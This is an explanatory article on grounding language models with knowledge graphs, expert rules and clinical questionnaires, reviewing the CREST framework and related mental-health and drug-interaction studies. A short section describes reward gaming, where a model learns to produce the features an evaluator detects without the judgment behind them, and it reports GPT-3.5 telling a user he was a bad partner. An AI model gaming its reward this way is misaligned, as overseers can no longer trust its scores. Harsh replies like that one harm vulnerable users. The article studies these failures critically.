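# Knowledge graphs and expert rules as grounding for language models

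## Knowledge graphs, expert rules and how they are attached to a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and what it learns about the world is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of facts. A knowledge graph stores facts as separate, readable statements, such as "ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug", which people can look up, dispute and correct. Researchers connect models to these graphs, and to rules written by experts, hoping that answers will stay consistent when a user rewords the question, be right more often, and come with reasons an expert can check. They want this most in fields like medicine, where professionals already work from written guidelines and a plausible mistake can injure someone.

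Computers worked from explicit knowledge long before language models existed. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the classic example of MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that took a patient's symptoms, searched a base of medical facts and rules about blood infections, and suggested diagnoses and treatments. People had to supply those facts and rules, and *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists acquiring knowledge among the bottlenecks of that older kind of AI.

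### Why the wording of a question matters

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. From these it estimates a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a procedure compares the estimate with the token that in fact followed and adjusts the model so that this token becomes more probable in that context. The probability of a whole text *x* of *N* tokens is then a product, which Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?*, use as their starting point:

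$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, including those in the question. Systems commonly pick the next token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. A patient might ask "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" or "Is Advil all right if I'm on warfarin?" Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, so both questions deserve the same answer. But the preceding tokens differ, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the resulting probabilities agree. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but rewording the question can still change the answer.

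A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state without looking anything up. *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the explicit knowledge in graphs and describes a trade-off between precision and recall, or roughly between being right and covering more facts. The makers of YAGO, a large public graph, put its accuracy above 95 percent, though at 95 percent, one statement in twenty would still be wrong. Google decided not to use one partly automatic method of building graphs in production, in part because its accuracy fell short of 99 percent. Graphs are also expensive to build.

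### Triples, graphs and ontologies

The smallest unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a single fact made up of a subject, a predicate (the relation) and an object (*LLM Inference Enhanced by External Knowledge*, 2025). Triples that share subjects and objects form a network. Scholars still disagree on a stricter definition of a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines it broadly as a graph of data used to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with nodes for the things of interest and edges for the relations between them.

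SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary for recording and retrieving clinical data, has this form. Its maintainers store it as tables of concepts, descriptions and relationships, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT January 2026 International Edition* (2026). Ibuprofen is concept 387207008. Find-A-Code's copy of the entry, *Ibuprofen 387207008*, contains the triple "ibuprofen, has disposition, cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitor" (cyclooxygenase is an enzyme involved in inflammation). It also places the drug in successively broader classes: cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitor, cyclooxygenase inhibitor, drug or medicament, and substance. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is larger and combines many vocabularies, including SNOMED CT. Its May 2026 edition has about 3.53 million concepts from 195 source vocabularies, according to *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026), a notice from the US National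 Library of Medicine.

The hierarchy of classes is part of the ontology, which defines what kinds of things and relations a graph may contain and what follows from them. Hogan and colleagues use two statements to show why an ontology is needed. A single edge of a graph can express "Santiago is the capital of Chile", but "All capitals are cities" applies to every capital, so expressing it takes an ontology or a rule. From the two statements, a program can deduce that Santiago is a city, although nobody entered that fact. In the same way, it can follow SNOMED CT's hierarchy to deduce that ibuprofen is a "drug or medicament".

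### Rules and process knowledge

An expert-defined rule is an instruction or condition that people who know the field have written down. Two triples and one rule make a complete, if tiny, body of medical knowledge:

- ibuprofen, is a, anti-inflammatory drug
- warfarin, is a, anticoagulant
- if a patient takes an anti-inflammatory drug and an anticoagulant, warn of bleeding

Anticoagulants slow the clotting of blood. The rule names neither ibuprofen nor warfarin; it applies to them because the triples put each drug in its class, and it will apply to naproxen as soon as someone adds naproxen to the graph. (Any current model has almost certainly met this particular warning many times in training. The example is useful because it is small.)

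Working rules are more complicated. *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, a draft guide from the health data standards body HL7 International, contains a rule that clinical experts developed for this same pair of drug classes. According to the rule, anti-inflammatory drugs hinder the blood platelets and can cause ulcers, which adds to the bleeding risk from warfarin. Diclofenac applied to the skin or eyes is an exception that requires no special precautions, since in one study a gel led to only about 6 percent of the absorption of an ordinary systemic dose. If the patient also takes a proton pump inhibitor or misoprostol, either of which may protect the stomach, the clinician should assess the risk and act if necessary. A patient who takes neither, and who is over 65 or has had an ulcer, should use the combination only if the benefit outweighs the risk. The guide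 also includes a version of the rule as executable logic, which HL7 International labels experimental.

Some expert knowledge is about how to do something and in what order. Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2022) call this process knowledge in *Process Knowledge-Infused AI* and describe a knowledge graph, by contrast, as "structured but not ordered". A graph can record that insomnia is a symptom of depression without specifying which question a clinician should ask next.

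Their standard example is the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with nine questions about the past two weeks. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams tested it on 6,000 patients in *The PHQ-9* (2001). The patient scores each question from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. A diagnosis of major depression follows a separate rule, which requires at least five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of pleasure. Thoughts of death or self-harm count if they occur at all. Before making a final diagnosis, the clinician must rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania.

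The order of questions matters more in other instruments. Sheth and colleagues compare the Columbia scale for suicide risk to a flow chart. For an anxiety questionnaire, they had clinicians tag and rank the follow-up questions in this order: whether the symptom is present, how often it occurs, its causes, remedies the patient has tried, and other symptoms. Training on such data gives a model an order to follow as well as facts to mention.

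### Four places to attach the knowledge

Agrawal and colleagues group the ways of connecting a graph to a model by stage: training, inference (when the model produces an answer) and validation. It helps to split inference in two, because giving a model facts and restricting what it may write are different operations that fail in different ways. We can try each of the four resulting categories on the warfarin question.

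A developer can turn the two triples and the rule into sentences and train the model further on them. SKILL, a method described in Agrawal and colleagues' survey, did this with synthetic sentences from Wikidata, a public graph. Other methods hide the names of key entities in a text and have the model fill them in. After this training, the model needs no lookup when the patient asks, but the knowledge has become parametric and nobody can inspect it. If the experts revise the rule, the developer has to retrain the model. *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (2025) lists this drawback along with the high cost of training. Storing a fact also does not ensure that the model will use it. Agrawal and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models could recall facts about new entities but had more trouble drawing inferences from them, as the bleeding rule requires.

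Retrieval-augmented generation adds information to the prompt without changing the model. A program spots "ibuprofen" and "warfarin" in the question, fetches the matching triples and the rule, and places them in the prompt before the model answers. KAPING, another method in the same survey, retrieves triples by matching entities in this way. An editor's correction can reach the next answer without retraining, and *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with knowledge injected during training. If a patient writes "Advil", however, retrieval fails unless the program can connect the brand name to ibuprofen. Even with the rule in the prompt, the model can still write something else, because the prompt shifts the probabilities of the next tokens without dictating them. In a stricter variant, the model translates the question into a formal query, a request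 in a database language that a computer runs exactly as written, so the facts come straight from the graph.

A program can also apply the knowledge while the model is writing. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every next token that would break a given constraint, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that an ontology can help set such constraints. Once a program has established that the bleeding rule applies to this patient, it could force the answer to open with a warning. But the constraint covers only what its author thought to include, so an answer that opens with the required warning could still go on to recommend a few tablets.

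Another approach is to let the model write freely and check its answer afterward. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a system named KGR that extracts the factual statements from a draft answer, validates them against a graph and rewrites the draft accordingly. If the draft said "Ibuprofen is a safe choice for your knee", a similar checker that also had the bleeding rule and the patient's prescriptions could replace the sentence with a warning. However, KGR uses a language model to extract and validate the statements, so a misreading at either step can let the error through.

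Nothing stops a developer from combining these. A system might retrieve the rule, constrain the form of the answer and check the result.

### Two meanings of grounding

Engineers use "grounding" for all these ways of tying a model's output to an explicit outside source of knowledge that a person can inspect. Training fits this description least well, since the source is no longer visible once training ends. Philosophers use the same word for the question of how words get their meaning, and the overlap causes confusion. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses. The engineers' sense is "epistemic" grounding, a link between an expression and information in a knowledge base. "Referential" grounding is whatever makes the word "Paris" refer to the actual city.

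In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the philosophical problem of grounding with a thought experiment about someone who tries to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols, never to the things they refer to. A knowledge graph has the same limitation, since it connects "ibuprofen" to "anti-inflammatory drug" but not to an actual tablet. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models do achieve referential grounding through training on human feedback, but their argument does not depend on a knowledge base and does not establish whether medical advice is accurate. MYCIN could suggest treatments even though, on Harnad's view, its symbols had no meaning apart from its human readers.

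### Consistency, reliability and two kinds of explanation

Claims about the benefits of grounding tend to combine several properties, though a system can have some without the others. The CREST framework, for instance, requires consistency, reliability, user-level explainability and safety.

A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to questions that mean the same thing and its answers do not contradict each other. It is reliable to the extent that a person can depend on its output being right. A model that replies "yes, go ahead" to both the ibuprofen question and the Advil question is consistent but dangerous. One that warns the patient nine times in ten is inconsistent, though it is right much more often. Reliability guarantees consistency only when a model is always right about a question that has one right answer.

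A model can also follow an expert instrument exactly and still be unreliable. In the PHQ-9 study, mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients without knowing their scores. Kroenke and colleagues report that 103 of the 580 had scored 10 or more, and that the interviewers diagnosed major depression in 36 of those. The questionnaire therefore identified most of the 41 patients who had major depression. But a model that administered and scored the PHQ-9 flawlessly, and then reported major depression at every score of 10 or above, would have been wrong in about two thirds of those cases.

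A user-level explanation uses the concepts of the person who must act on it, such as a clinician. *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI* (2021) contrasts it with "system oriented explanations", which describe low-level features and are of little help to an expert in the field. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the answer. Guo and colleagues find a "fidelity gap" in popular tools such as LIME and SHAP, which fit a simpler model around a single prediction after it has been made, then explain the simpler model instead of the original.

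Suppose a model advises against giving ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin and adds that anti-inflammatory drugs impair platelet function. A pharmacist can follow this explanation, and the pharmacology is correct. The explanation may still be unfaithful if the warning came from how often "warfarin" and "avoid" occur together in the training text and would have appeared without the rule in the prompt. A full record of the numbers inside the model would be faithful but useless to a pharmacist. Sheth and colleagues illustrate an intermediate approach, in which software takes the phrases that a trained network marked as important, looks them up in SNOMED CT and draws a tree of related concepts. A clinician will recognize the concepts, but the tree is faithful only if those phrases drove the network's decision.

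An answer can have nearly all of these virtues and still be wrong. If a patient on warfarin asks about diclofenac gel for a sore knee, a program that applies the simple bleeding rule to the letter will warn against it, however the patient phrases the question, because diclofenac is an anti-inflammatory drug. The program will cite the rule, which is the true cause of the warning and which any nurse can understand. But under HL7 International's fuller rule, the gel needs no special precautions. A model with no rule, relying on its training, might have answered correctly.

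## The CREST framework and its tests in mental health

Gaur and Sheth (2023) proposed the CREST framework in *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*, which *AI Magazine* published in 2024. The framework aims to use explicit knowledge to make systems consistent, reliable, explainable and safe. Gaur and Sheth expect these four properties together to produce trust, the T in the name. Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, such as a language model, with explicit symbols, such as triples and rules. Most of the evidence comes from mental health and uses the PHQ-9.

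Gaur and Sheth start from pairs of questions that ought to get the same answer. ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer when asked whether girls should "be given the car" but answered confidently that they should "be allowed to drive the car". Gaur and Sheth suggest that two triples, "car, is related to, drive" and "drive, requires, driver license", would have made its answers consistent. Another of their pairs is less convincing. They treat "Should I take sedatives for coping with my relationship issues?" and "Should I take Xanax?" as the same question, but the second gives no reason for taking the drug, and a doctor might well answer the two differently. A graph can record that Xanax is a sedative but can't supply the patient's reason for taking it.

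### The parts of the framework

CREST first uses knowledge graphs to reword a user's question, so that training and testing cover many phrasings. It may substitute broader terms, turning "harassment" into "mistreatment" and "boys" or "girls" into "students". It may also make small changes to look for weaknesses in the model. Gaur and Sheth took a passage about loneliness and changed "terrible" to "horrible", "funny" to "sarcastic" and "childish" to "youngsters". The model Flan-T5 classified the original as negative with 86.6 percent confidence and the altered version as positive with 61.8 percent. The second classification is wrong, because the passage is still plainly unhappy. But replacing the insult "childish" with "youngsters" changed the meaning as well as the wording.

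The reworded input goes to an ensemble, a group of models that work on the same task. A simple ensemble averages or weights their outputs. A more elaborate one learns during training how much weight to give each model, and the version that Gaur and Sheth favor brings outside knowledge into that training. They compare the models to human annotators and propose measuring the models' reliability with the statistics researchers use to measure agreement between annotators, such as Cohen's kappa. However, models trained on much the same text can agree on a wrong answer.

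Some models in CREST, which Gaur and Sheth call KnowLLMs, learn from triples. A KnowLLM learns to predict the parts of a triple in order, as an ordinary model learns to predict the next word, and a pruning step removes doubtful links. Its knowledge is then stored in its parameters, but one of its uses is to evaluate what other models write.

The core of the framework is an evaluator that compares each output with a graph or a clinical guideline while the ensemble trains. It rewards output that contains the right concepts and penalizes output that lacks them or contradicts the graph, even if that output closely resembles the reference answer. Gaur and Sheth imagine a user who has trouble concentrating "while reading the newspaper or watching television". They expect a model without an evaluator to give generic advice about mindfulness and distractions, and a model with one to ask about sleep.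 The example is easy because the complaint repeats a PHQ-9 item almost word for word.

### What a reward for matching can teach

An earlier system, *ProKnow* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2023), used a similar reward to train models to ask follow-up questions about depression and anxiety. It scores each candidate question on four terms: its probability under the language model, its place in an order that psychiatrists set, its similarity to a mental health knowledge base, and its match with a "safety lexicon" of clinical words. The model is penalized for low-scoring questions. The researchers reported that the questions became 89 percent safer and that the squared error in the order of the questions fell by 96 percent.

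Roy and colleagues define safety unusually, as a match between the concepts in a question and the lexicon, which includes "anxious", "depressed", "sweating" and "Prozac". By that standard, "Is it your own fault that you're depressed?" would match, but "Is someone with you right now?" would not. (The published algorithm picks the candidate with the least overlap, which contradicts the text and is presumably a notation error.) The result on question order is more meaningful because psychiatrists ranked the questions and a program can check a ranking directly.

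Any reward for matching expert knowledge has this weakness to some degree, because it covers only the features that the evaluator can detect. A model can learn to produce those features without the judgment behind them. Gaur and Sheth warn that spurious rewards can lead to deceptive training, and they recommend training on paraphrases and watching for large swings in the reward.

### Building a questionnaire into training

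The remaining part of CREST is tuning on process knowledge, which uses an existing method called process knowledge-infused learning. *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with the Columbia suicide scale, and *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* (Roy, Zi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to the PHQ-9. The method places the questionnaire's conditions between the post and the label, whereas in ordinary training a model has to learn the clinician's reasoning from posts and final labels alone.

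A language model first turns the post and each condition into lists of numbers called embeddings, which tend to lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. A post meets condition *j* when the similarity *S* between its embedding and the condition's embedding reaches a threshold θ. A label applies when the post meets every condition in the set *R* that the label requires:

$$\prod_{j\in R}\mathbf{1}\big[S(e_x,e_j)\ge\theta_j\big]=1$$

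Each bracket equals 1 if the post meets that condition and 0 otherwise, so failing any one condition makes the product 0. The 2023 version of the Columbia scale has six conditions, which run from a wish to be dead to an aborted attempt. A post that meets only the first is labeled "indication". A post that meets the first two is labeled "ideation", the first five "behavior", and all six "attempt". Suppose a post scores 0.62 on the first condition and 0.55 on the second, both above their thresholds of 0.50, but falls short on the third. It is labeled "ideation", and a clinician can see which two conditions produced the label.

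Training finds the thresholds that best reproduce the experts' labels, six for the Columbia scale and nine for the PHQ-9. Roy and colleagues searched for them on a grid of values or with Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the error to step toward its minimum.

The resulting explanation is faithful in that the listed conditions determine the label, but the similarity scores behind those conditions come from embeddings that people cannot interpret. The rule is deterministic but its inputs are estimates, so the "deterministic nature" that Sheth and colleagues attribute to process knowledge applies only to the rule. When Roy and colleagues examined the explanations that experts had rejected, they found that models confused casual remarks with serious ones. For example, one Reddit user had written about wanting to die of boredom in class, well before describing a real clinical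 problem.

Converting a clinical instrument into code can also change its criteria. These Columbia rules require all six conditions for the label "attempt", so a person who describes an aborted attempt but no specific plan does not get it. For the PHQ-9, the program labels a post as depression if it meets any one of the nine conditions. A post about insomnia alone would therefore qualify, although the questionnaire's own rule for major depression requires at least five symptoms.

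Gaur and Sheth describe the method differently. According to them, it works on "a simple Gumble Max function" (the usual spelling is Gumbel) that lets guidelines take part in training a model from end to end. The Gumbel trick is a way of making a random choice among options, as Balog, Tripuraneni and colleagues (2017), in *Lost Relatives of the Gumbel Trick*, explain. If a model gives nine possible questions the probabilities *p*, a program adds a random number *g*, drawn from a particular distribution, to the logarithm of each probability and takes the largest result:

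$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(\log p_i+g_i)$$

Each question then wins exactly as often as its probability dictates. In training, however, a hard choice like this is an obstacle. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the winner as it was, so the training procedure gets no signal about which way to adjust them. A softened version, Gumbel-softmax, replaces the single winner with a set of weights:

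$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log p_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}$$

When the constant τ is small, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, but the weights still change smoothly with the probabilities. *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever* (2019) uses this to jointly train two programs, one that looks up rows in a knowledge base and one that writes the reply. A similar step could allow training to use errors in a model's final answer to correct its choice of guideline question.

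But the 2023 paper that Gaur and Sheth cite for the method contains no Gumbel step. Its method fits a few thresholds on top of a language model's embeddings, so the results are not evidence that a guideline can shape the training of the whole model.

The method improved performance by up to 14 percent on suicide risk and 23 percent on depression, compared with the same language models without the questionnaire. The most accurate system on both datasets, though, was Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model. Roy and colleagues simply asked it about each condition in turn, then applied the rule to its answers. They don't report results for that model without the questionnaire, so its lead may come from the stronger model, the questionnaire or both.

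Roy and colleagues also asked experts who had helped build the suicide dataset to rate the explanations. The experts found the new method's explanations useful 70 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those of the ordinary models, which were highlighted words. However, the experts had been told that humans wrote the new method's explanations and language models wrote the others. This was meant to control for bias, but it could equally have biased the ratings toward the new method.

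### Unsafe replies and rules of thumb

Gaur and Sheth make the case for CREST with two experiments on models that had no outside knowledge. In one, a user asked GPT-3.5 whether sudden panic attacks made him a bad boyfriend, weird or insane, and the prompt included an instruction about communicating honestly with one's partner. The model replied kindly, but when the question became "Could it be that I'm a deficient partner, irregular, slipping into madness?", it answered that of course he was a bad partner. It gave replies of this kind in 6 of 20 runs.

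From this rate, Gaur and Sheth estimate that if 100 million people used the model and 30 percent asked such questions, about 9 million could receive harmful replies. Twenty runs of one question are too few to support that figure. Even for this question, the 95 percent confidence interval for a rate of 6 in 20 is about 12 to 54 percent. It is also unclear whether the rewording caused the harmful replies. The new version is harsher and leaves out the panic attacks, and they give no separate rate for the original wording. A model that draws its tokens at random might have produced both replies to the same wording.

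The other experiment is far larger. It covers seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2, and 20,000 samples from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of moral questions with "rules of thumb" for answering them. Gaur and Sheth reworded each question, kept the rule in the prompt fixed, and asked the model which rule it had learned. They compared the model's answer with the rule in the prompt using BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure how similar two texts are. Even for the best models, the similarity stayed below 0.5.

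They conclude that most models do not follow their instructions, but the measure is indirect. How well a model describes a rule does not reliably show whether it follows the rule. Their measure of safety, the emotional tone of the reply, is even weaker. A cheerful message telling a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen would be rated safe.

Gaur's group later measured consistency more directly in *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024). They took 10,000 questions from the same corpus, expanded them to 50,000 with paraphrases, and collected answers from 11 models. They then derived a rule of thumb from each question and answer and compared the rules across paraphrases, so a model scored well if its answers kept to the same principle. The best score was 0.681, where higher means more consistent, and GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4. The study also found that consistency and accuracy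 were separate problems. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and researchers have since built newer tests for newer models, so none of these figures describes current systems.

### The PRIMATE depression data

The only results for CREST itself come from a dataset called PRIMATE. In *Learning to Automate Follow-up Question Generation using Process Knowledge for Depression Triage*, Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) built the dataset from 2,003 posts on a Reddit forum for people seeking help with depression. Five crowd workers marked whether each post already answered each of the nine PHQ-9 questions, so that an assistant could learn to ask only the unanswered ones. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 67 to 85 percent after mental health professionals reviewed the work.

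Gaur and Sheth built a small CREST ensemble from two versions of the T5 language model. With knowledge included, it beat a prompted GPT-3.5 by 6 percent on "PHQ-9 answerability", which measures how well the system's yes-or-no predictions match PRIMATE's labels. It also beat GPT-3.5 by 21 percent on the follow-up questions each system wrote, as scored by BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

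Gaur and Sheth plot results for GPT-3.5, CREST, and CREST with added knowledge. The difference between the two CREST systems would isolate the effect of the added knowledge, but both percentages are gains over GPT-3.5. CREST also uses different models, a different number of them, and training instead of prompting, so the comparison with GPT-3.5 cannot show whether the graph, the evaluator or the process knowledge produced the gains. Gaur and Sheth call the results preliminary and do not report how much they varied across repeated runs.

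Another problem with the BLEURT gain is that the score compares the generated questions with the PHQ-9 questions. A system that copied the questionnaire would score extremely well, even if the user had already answered half of it. If the evaluator rewards resemblance to the PHQ-9 during training, as CREST proposes, then BLEURT largely measures whether the system learned to imitate the questionnaire.

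Gupta and colleagues had already encountered this difficulty. They trained a T5 model on Reddit questions that had a BLEURT score of at least 0.60 against an extended PHQ-9, then used BLEURT to grade the model too. About 71 percent of its questions scored above 0.5, compared with 12 percent for T5 without this training. But BLEURT matched the generated question "Wtf?" most closely to "Do you have hope?". In one of their examples, the trained model's questions were relevant but did not assess how severe the depression was.

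The answerability gain depends on whether PRIMATE's labels are right. Early results suggested a problem with the labels for anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure. Crowd workers had marked it as present in 949 posts and absent in 1,054, a nearly even split that should help a classifier. But the classifier that Gupta and colleagues trained never exceeded a Matthews correlation of 0.19 for anhedonia, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while it reached 0.70 for suicidal thoughts.

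Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, had a practicing clinical psychology intern reread 170 posts for signs of anhedonia. The intern's labels distinguished posts that merely mentioned the symptom from those with clear evidence of it. Agreement with PRIMATE's labels was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 9 percent for mentions and 3 percent for clear evidence. Of the posts labeled positive in PRIMATE, the intern found that only 27 percent mentioned the symptom and 9 percent gave clear evidence of it. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing someone else.

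This does not establish an error rate for the whole dataset, because one annotator checked only one symptom, which is notoriously hard to define. Milintsevich and colleagues also chose posts on which a model had disagreed with PRIMATE about at least one symptom, and such posts probably contain more bad labels than average. Still, errors in labeling anhedonia matter because a PHQ-9 diagnosis requires either anhedonia or low mood. A system that matches the labels 6 percent better may agree more with clinicians or only with the crowd workers.

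Neither measure tests whether CREST gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Gaur and Sheth leave that for future work, so they have not tested consistency, the C in CREST, with the knowledge included.

### Later work from the same researchers

In 2025 and 2026, members of these groups tested some of the ingredients separately. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested whether four models use the expert definitions in their prompts. They had the models classify texts, then swapped the definitions among the labels. On posts about mental well-being, GPT-4's Matthews correlation fell from 0.35 to an average of 0.17. It would have stayed at 0.35 if GPT-4 had ignored the definitions, and dropped to about zero if it had followed them completely. On a general reasoning task, where GPT-4 presumably had stronger prior knowledge of the labels,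 the score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74. The researchers call the use of definitions "neither guaranteed nor consistent".

A much more controlled study followed in September 2026, with Gaur and Sheth among its authors. Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, tested 31 techniques on 1,635 posts about suicide, in roughly 300 runs. A system had to give each post a risk level, find the passages that justified it, and detect 24 clinical factors such as hopelessness. Only five techniques brought reliable gains. Several of the 31 were ways of adding explicit knowledge:

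| Knowledge added | Task | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written definitions of the 24 factors | Detecting the factors | 0.3795 | 0.6172 |
| Written description of what counts as evidence | Finding the passages | 0.7787 | 0.4830 |
| Hand-written rules applied to the whole post | Risk level | 0.7858 | 0.7841 |
| A layer of named clinical concepts inside the model | Risk level | 0.7403 | 0.7358 |

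The model had to decide whether each definition from the annotators' manual described the post. This helped more than any other technique. The same approach failed on the passages because the manual doesn't define which words count as evidence, so the description could only restate the task. The rules did help slightly once Shelat and colleagues applied them only to the passages that other models had marked as evidence. The gain was 0.0018, and it appeared in 99 percent of resamples of the data, but the rules fired on only 8 posts.

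In the study, averaging two runs of the same recipe brought no measurable gain, whereas adding two models with different architectures helped. This is also relevant to CREST's ensemble, whose two models were both versions of T5.

Shelat and colleagues also ran one factor-detection setup three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 0.5963, 0.6125 and 0.5176. Their dataset is about the size of PRIMATE. The tasks and scores differ, so results on PRIMATE would not vary by exactly the same amount, but a 6 percent gain without repeated runs could easily be due to chance.

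## What logic can guarantee about a model's output

The results for CREST and related systems are scores on samples, and another sample or random seed would have given different scores. Logic gives firmer evidence, but about a narrower question. Guo and colleagues describe verification as formally proving that a system follows a given rule, even when its neural network works with probabilities. A computer can produce such a proof for a model's answer, but the proof depends on conditions that the computer can't fully check by itself.

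### Entailment and soundness

A set of statements entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible situation in which all the statements are true. Suppose a patient named Ana asks about her painkillers, and a program has these four statements:

1. Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug.
2. Warfarin is an anticoagulant.
3. Ana takes ibuprofen and warfarin.
4. Anyone who takes an anti-inflammatory drug and an anticoagulant needs a bleeding warning.

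Together they entail "Ana needs a bleeding warning". They do not entail "Ana will bleed", because she could take both drugs for years without harm and all four statements would still be true. If *M* stands for the general knowledge (statements 1, 2 and 4), *P* for the information about Ana and *C* for the conclusion, logicians write entailment like this:

$$M\wedge P\models C$$

A method of inference is sound if it derives only conclusions that the premises entail. Here a program can work out that Ana takes an anti-inflammatory drug, then that she takes an anticoagulant, and then apply statement 4. Each step is sound, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The program will also give the same answer to "Can I take Advil?" and "Can I take ibuprofen?" if both questions translate into the same formula.

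The guarantee is therefore conditional. A conclusion is right if the rules are right, the facts are right and the translation from text into logic is right. (The software must also be free of bugs, which is usually a smaller worry.)

Statement 4 fails the condition on rules because it entails a warning for diclofenac gel, which HL7 International's fuller rule exempts. Suppose an expert tries to fix this by adding "Patients whose only anti-inflammatory drug is diclofenac gel need no bleeding warning" but leaves statement 4 unchanged. The rules now contradict each other for a patient on warfarin whose only anti-inflammatory drug is the gel. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every conclusion, because no possible situation makes them all true. A program that doesn't check for contradictions could then "prove" that this patient needs a warning, needs no warning, or should double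 the dose of warfarin.

Facts can be wrong too. Ana may have stopped taking warfarin in the spring while her record still lists it. Experts can also overlook errors in the general facts, especially if a language model wrote them. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 write the facts for an expert system in a form that people could correct. Of the 250 facts they verified, 248 (99.2 percent) were right, though by their statistical bound the true share could be as low as 90.6 percent. Even at 99.2 percent, a conclusion that needs ten independent facts would have all ten right only about 92 percent of the time.

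The translation can fail even when everyone is careful. If Ana writes "I'm on a blood thinner", a program might record that she takes an anticoagulant. But people also use the phrase for clopidogrel, which acts on platelets and isn't an anticoagulant. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* describes this danger for written requirements, where a language model translating an ambiguous sentence may silently commit to one reading. The proof that follows is valid for that reading, but its conclusion may not apply to Ana.

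### What the graph leaves out

Suppose the graph is missing statement 1, that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug. The program can no longer derive Ana's warning. Its designers have to choose an assumption that determines what it should conclude instead.

Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it. This suits lists meant to be complete, such as a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. Under the open-world assumption, the program treats such a statement as unknown. This suits most medical knowledge, since a drug interaction may be missing from a graph because nobody has studied it or because an editor has not added it yet.

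The choice to treat missing facts as false can be hidden in the software. Garrido-Merchán and Puente store their facts in Prolog, a logic programming language that answers "false" when it fails to prove a query. Their method has the user limit how many related concepts the language model may list for each concept, so a fact can be missing just because the list was full. A drug database built this way might answer "false" when asked whether ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, and a reader could easily conclude that the combination is safe.

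Sometimes the closed-world assumption is the more cautious one. HL7 International's rule depends on whether the patient takes a proton pump inhibitor, which may protect the stomach. Patients in many countries can buy these drugs without a prescription, so a prescription record that lists none doesn't show whether the patient takes one. A closed-world program would conclude that Ana takes none and apply the stricter advice, while an open-world program would have to ask her. If the closed-world program is wrong, Ana might take an unnecessary precaution, but wrongly assuming that an unlisted drug interaction doesn't exist could lead to a hemorrhage. Designers can choose either assumption for each relation in the graph.

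### Keeping a model on the paths of a graph

One way to avoid translating a model's free text is to let it write only statements that the graph already contains. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, built a system that does this with constrained decoding. It answers a question in five steps:

1. A program finds the entities in the question and collects every path of up to two triples that starts from them.
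2. It writes each path as a line of text, splits the line into tokens and stores the tokens in a prefix tree, where paths that begin the same way share a branch.
3. A small language model writes a path one token at a time. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that would leave the tree to zero.
4. Once the path is complete, the restriction ends and the small model proposes an answer based on it. The system keeps the ten most probable pairs of path and answer.
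5. A larger general model reads all ten and writes the final answer, with no restriction.

With the SNOMED CT facts about ibuprofen in the tree, the small model could write "ibuprofen, has disposition, cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitor" but not "ibuprofen, is a, antibiotic", because the tree has no branch for that sequence.

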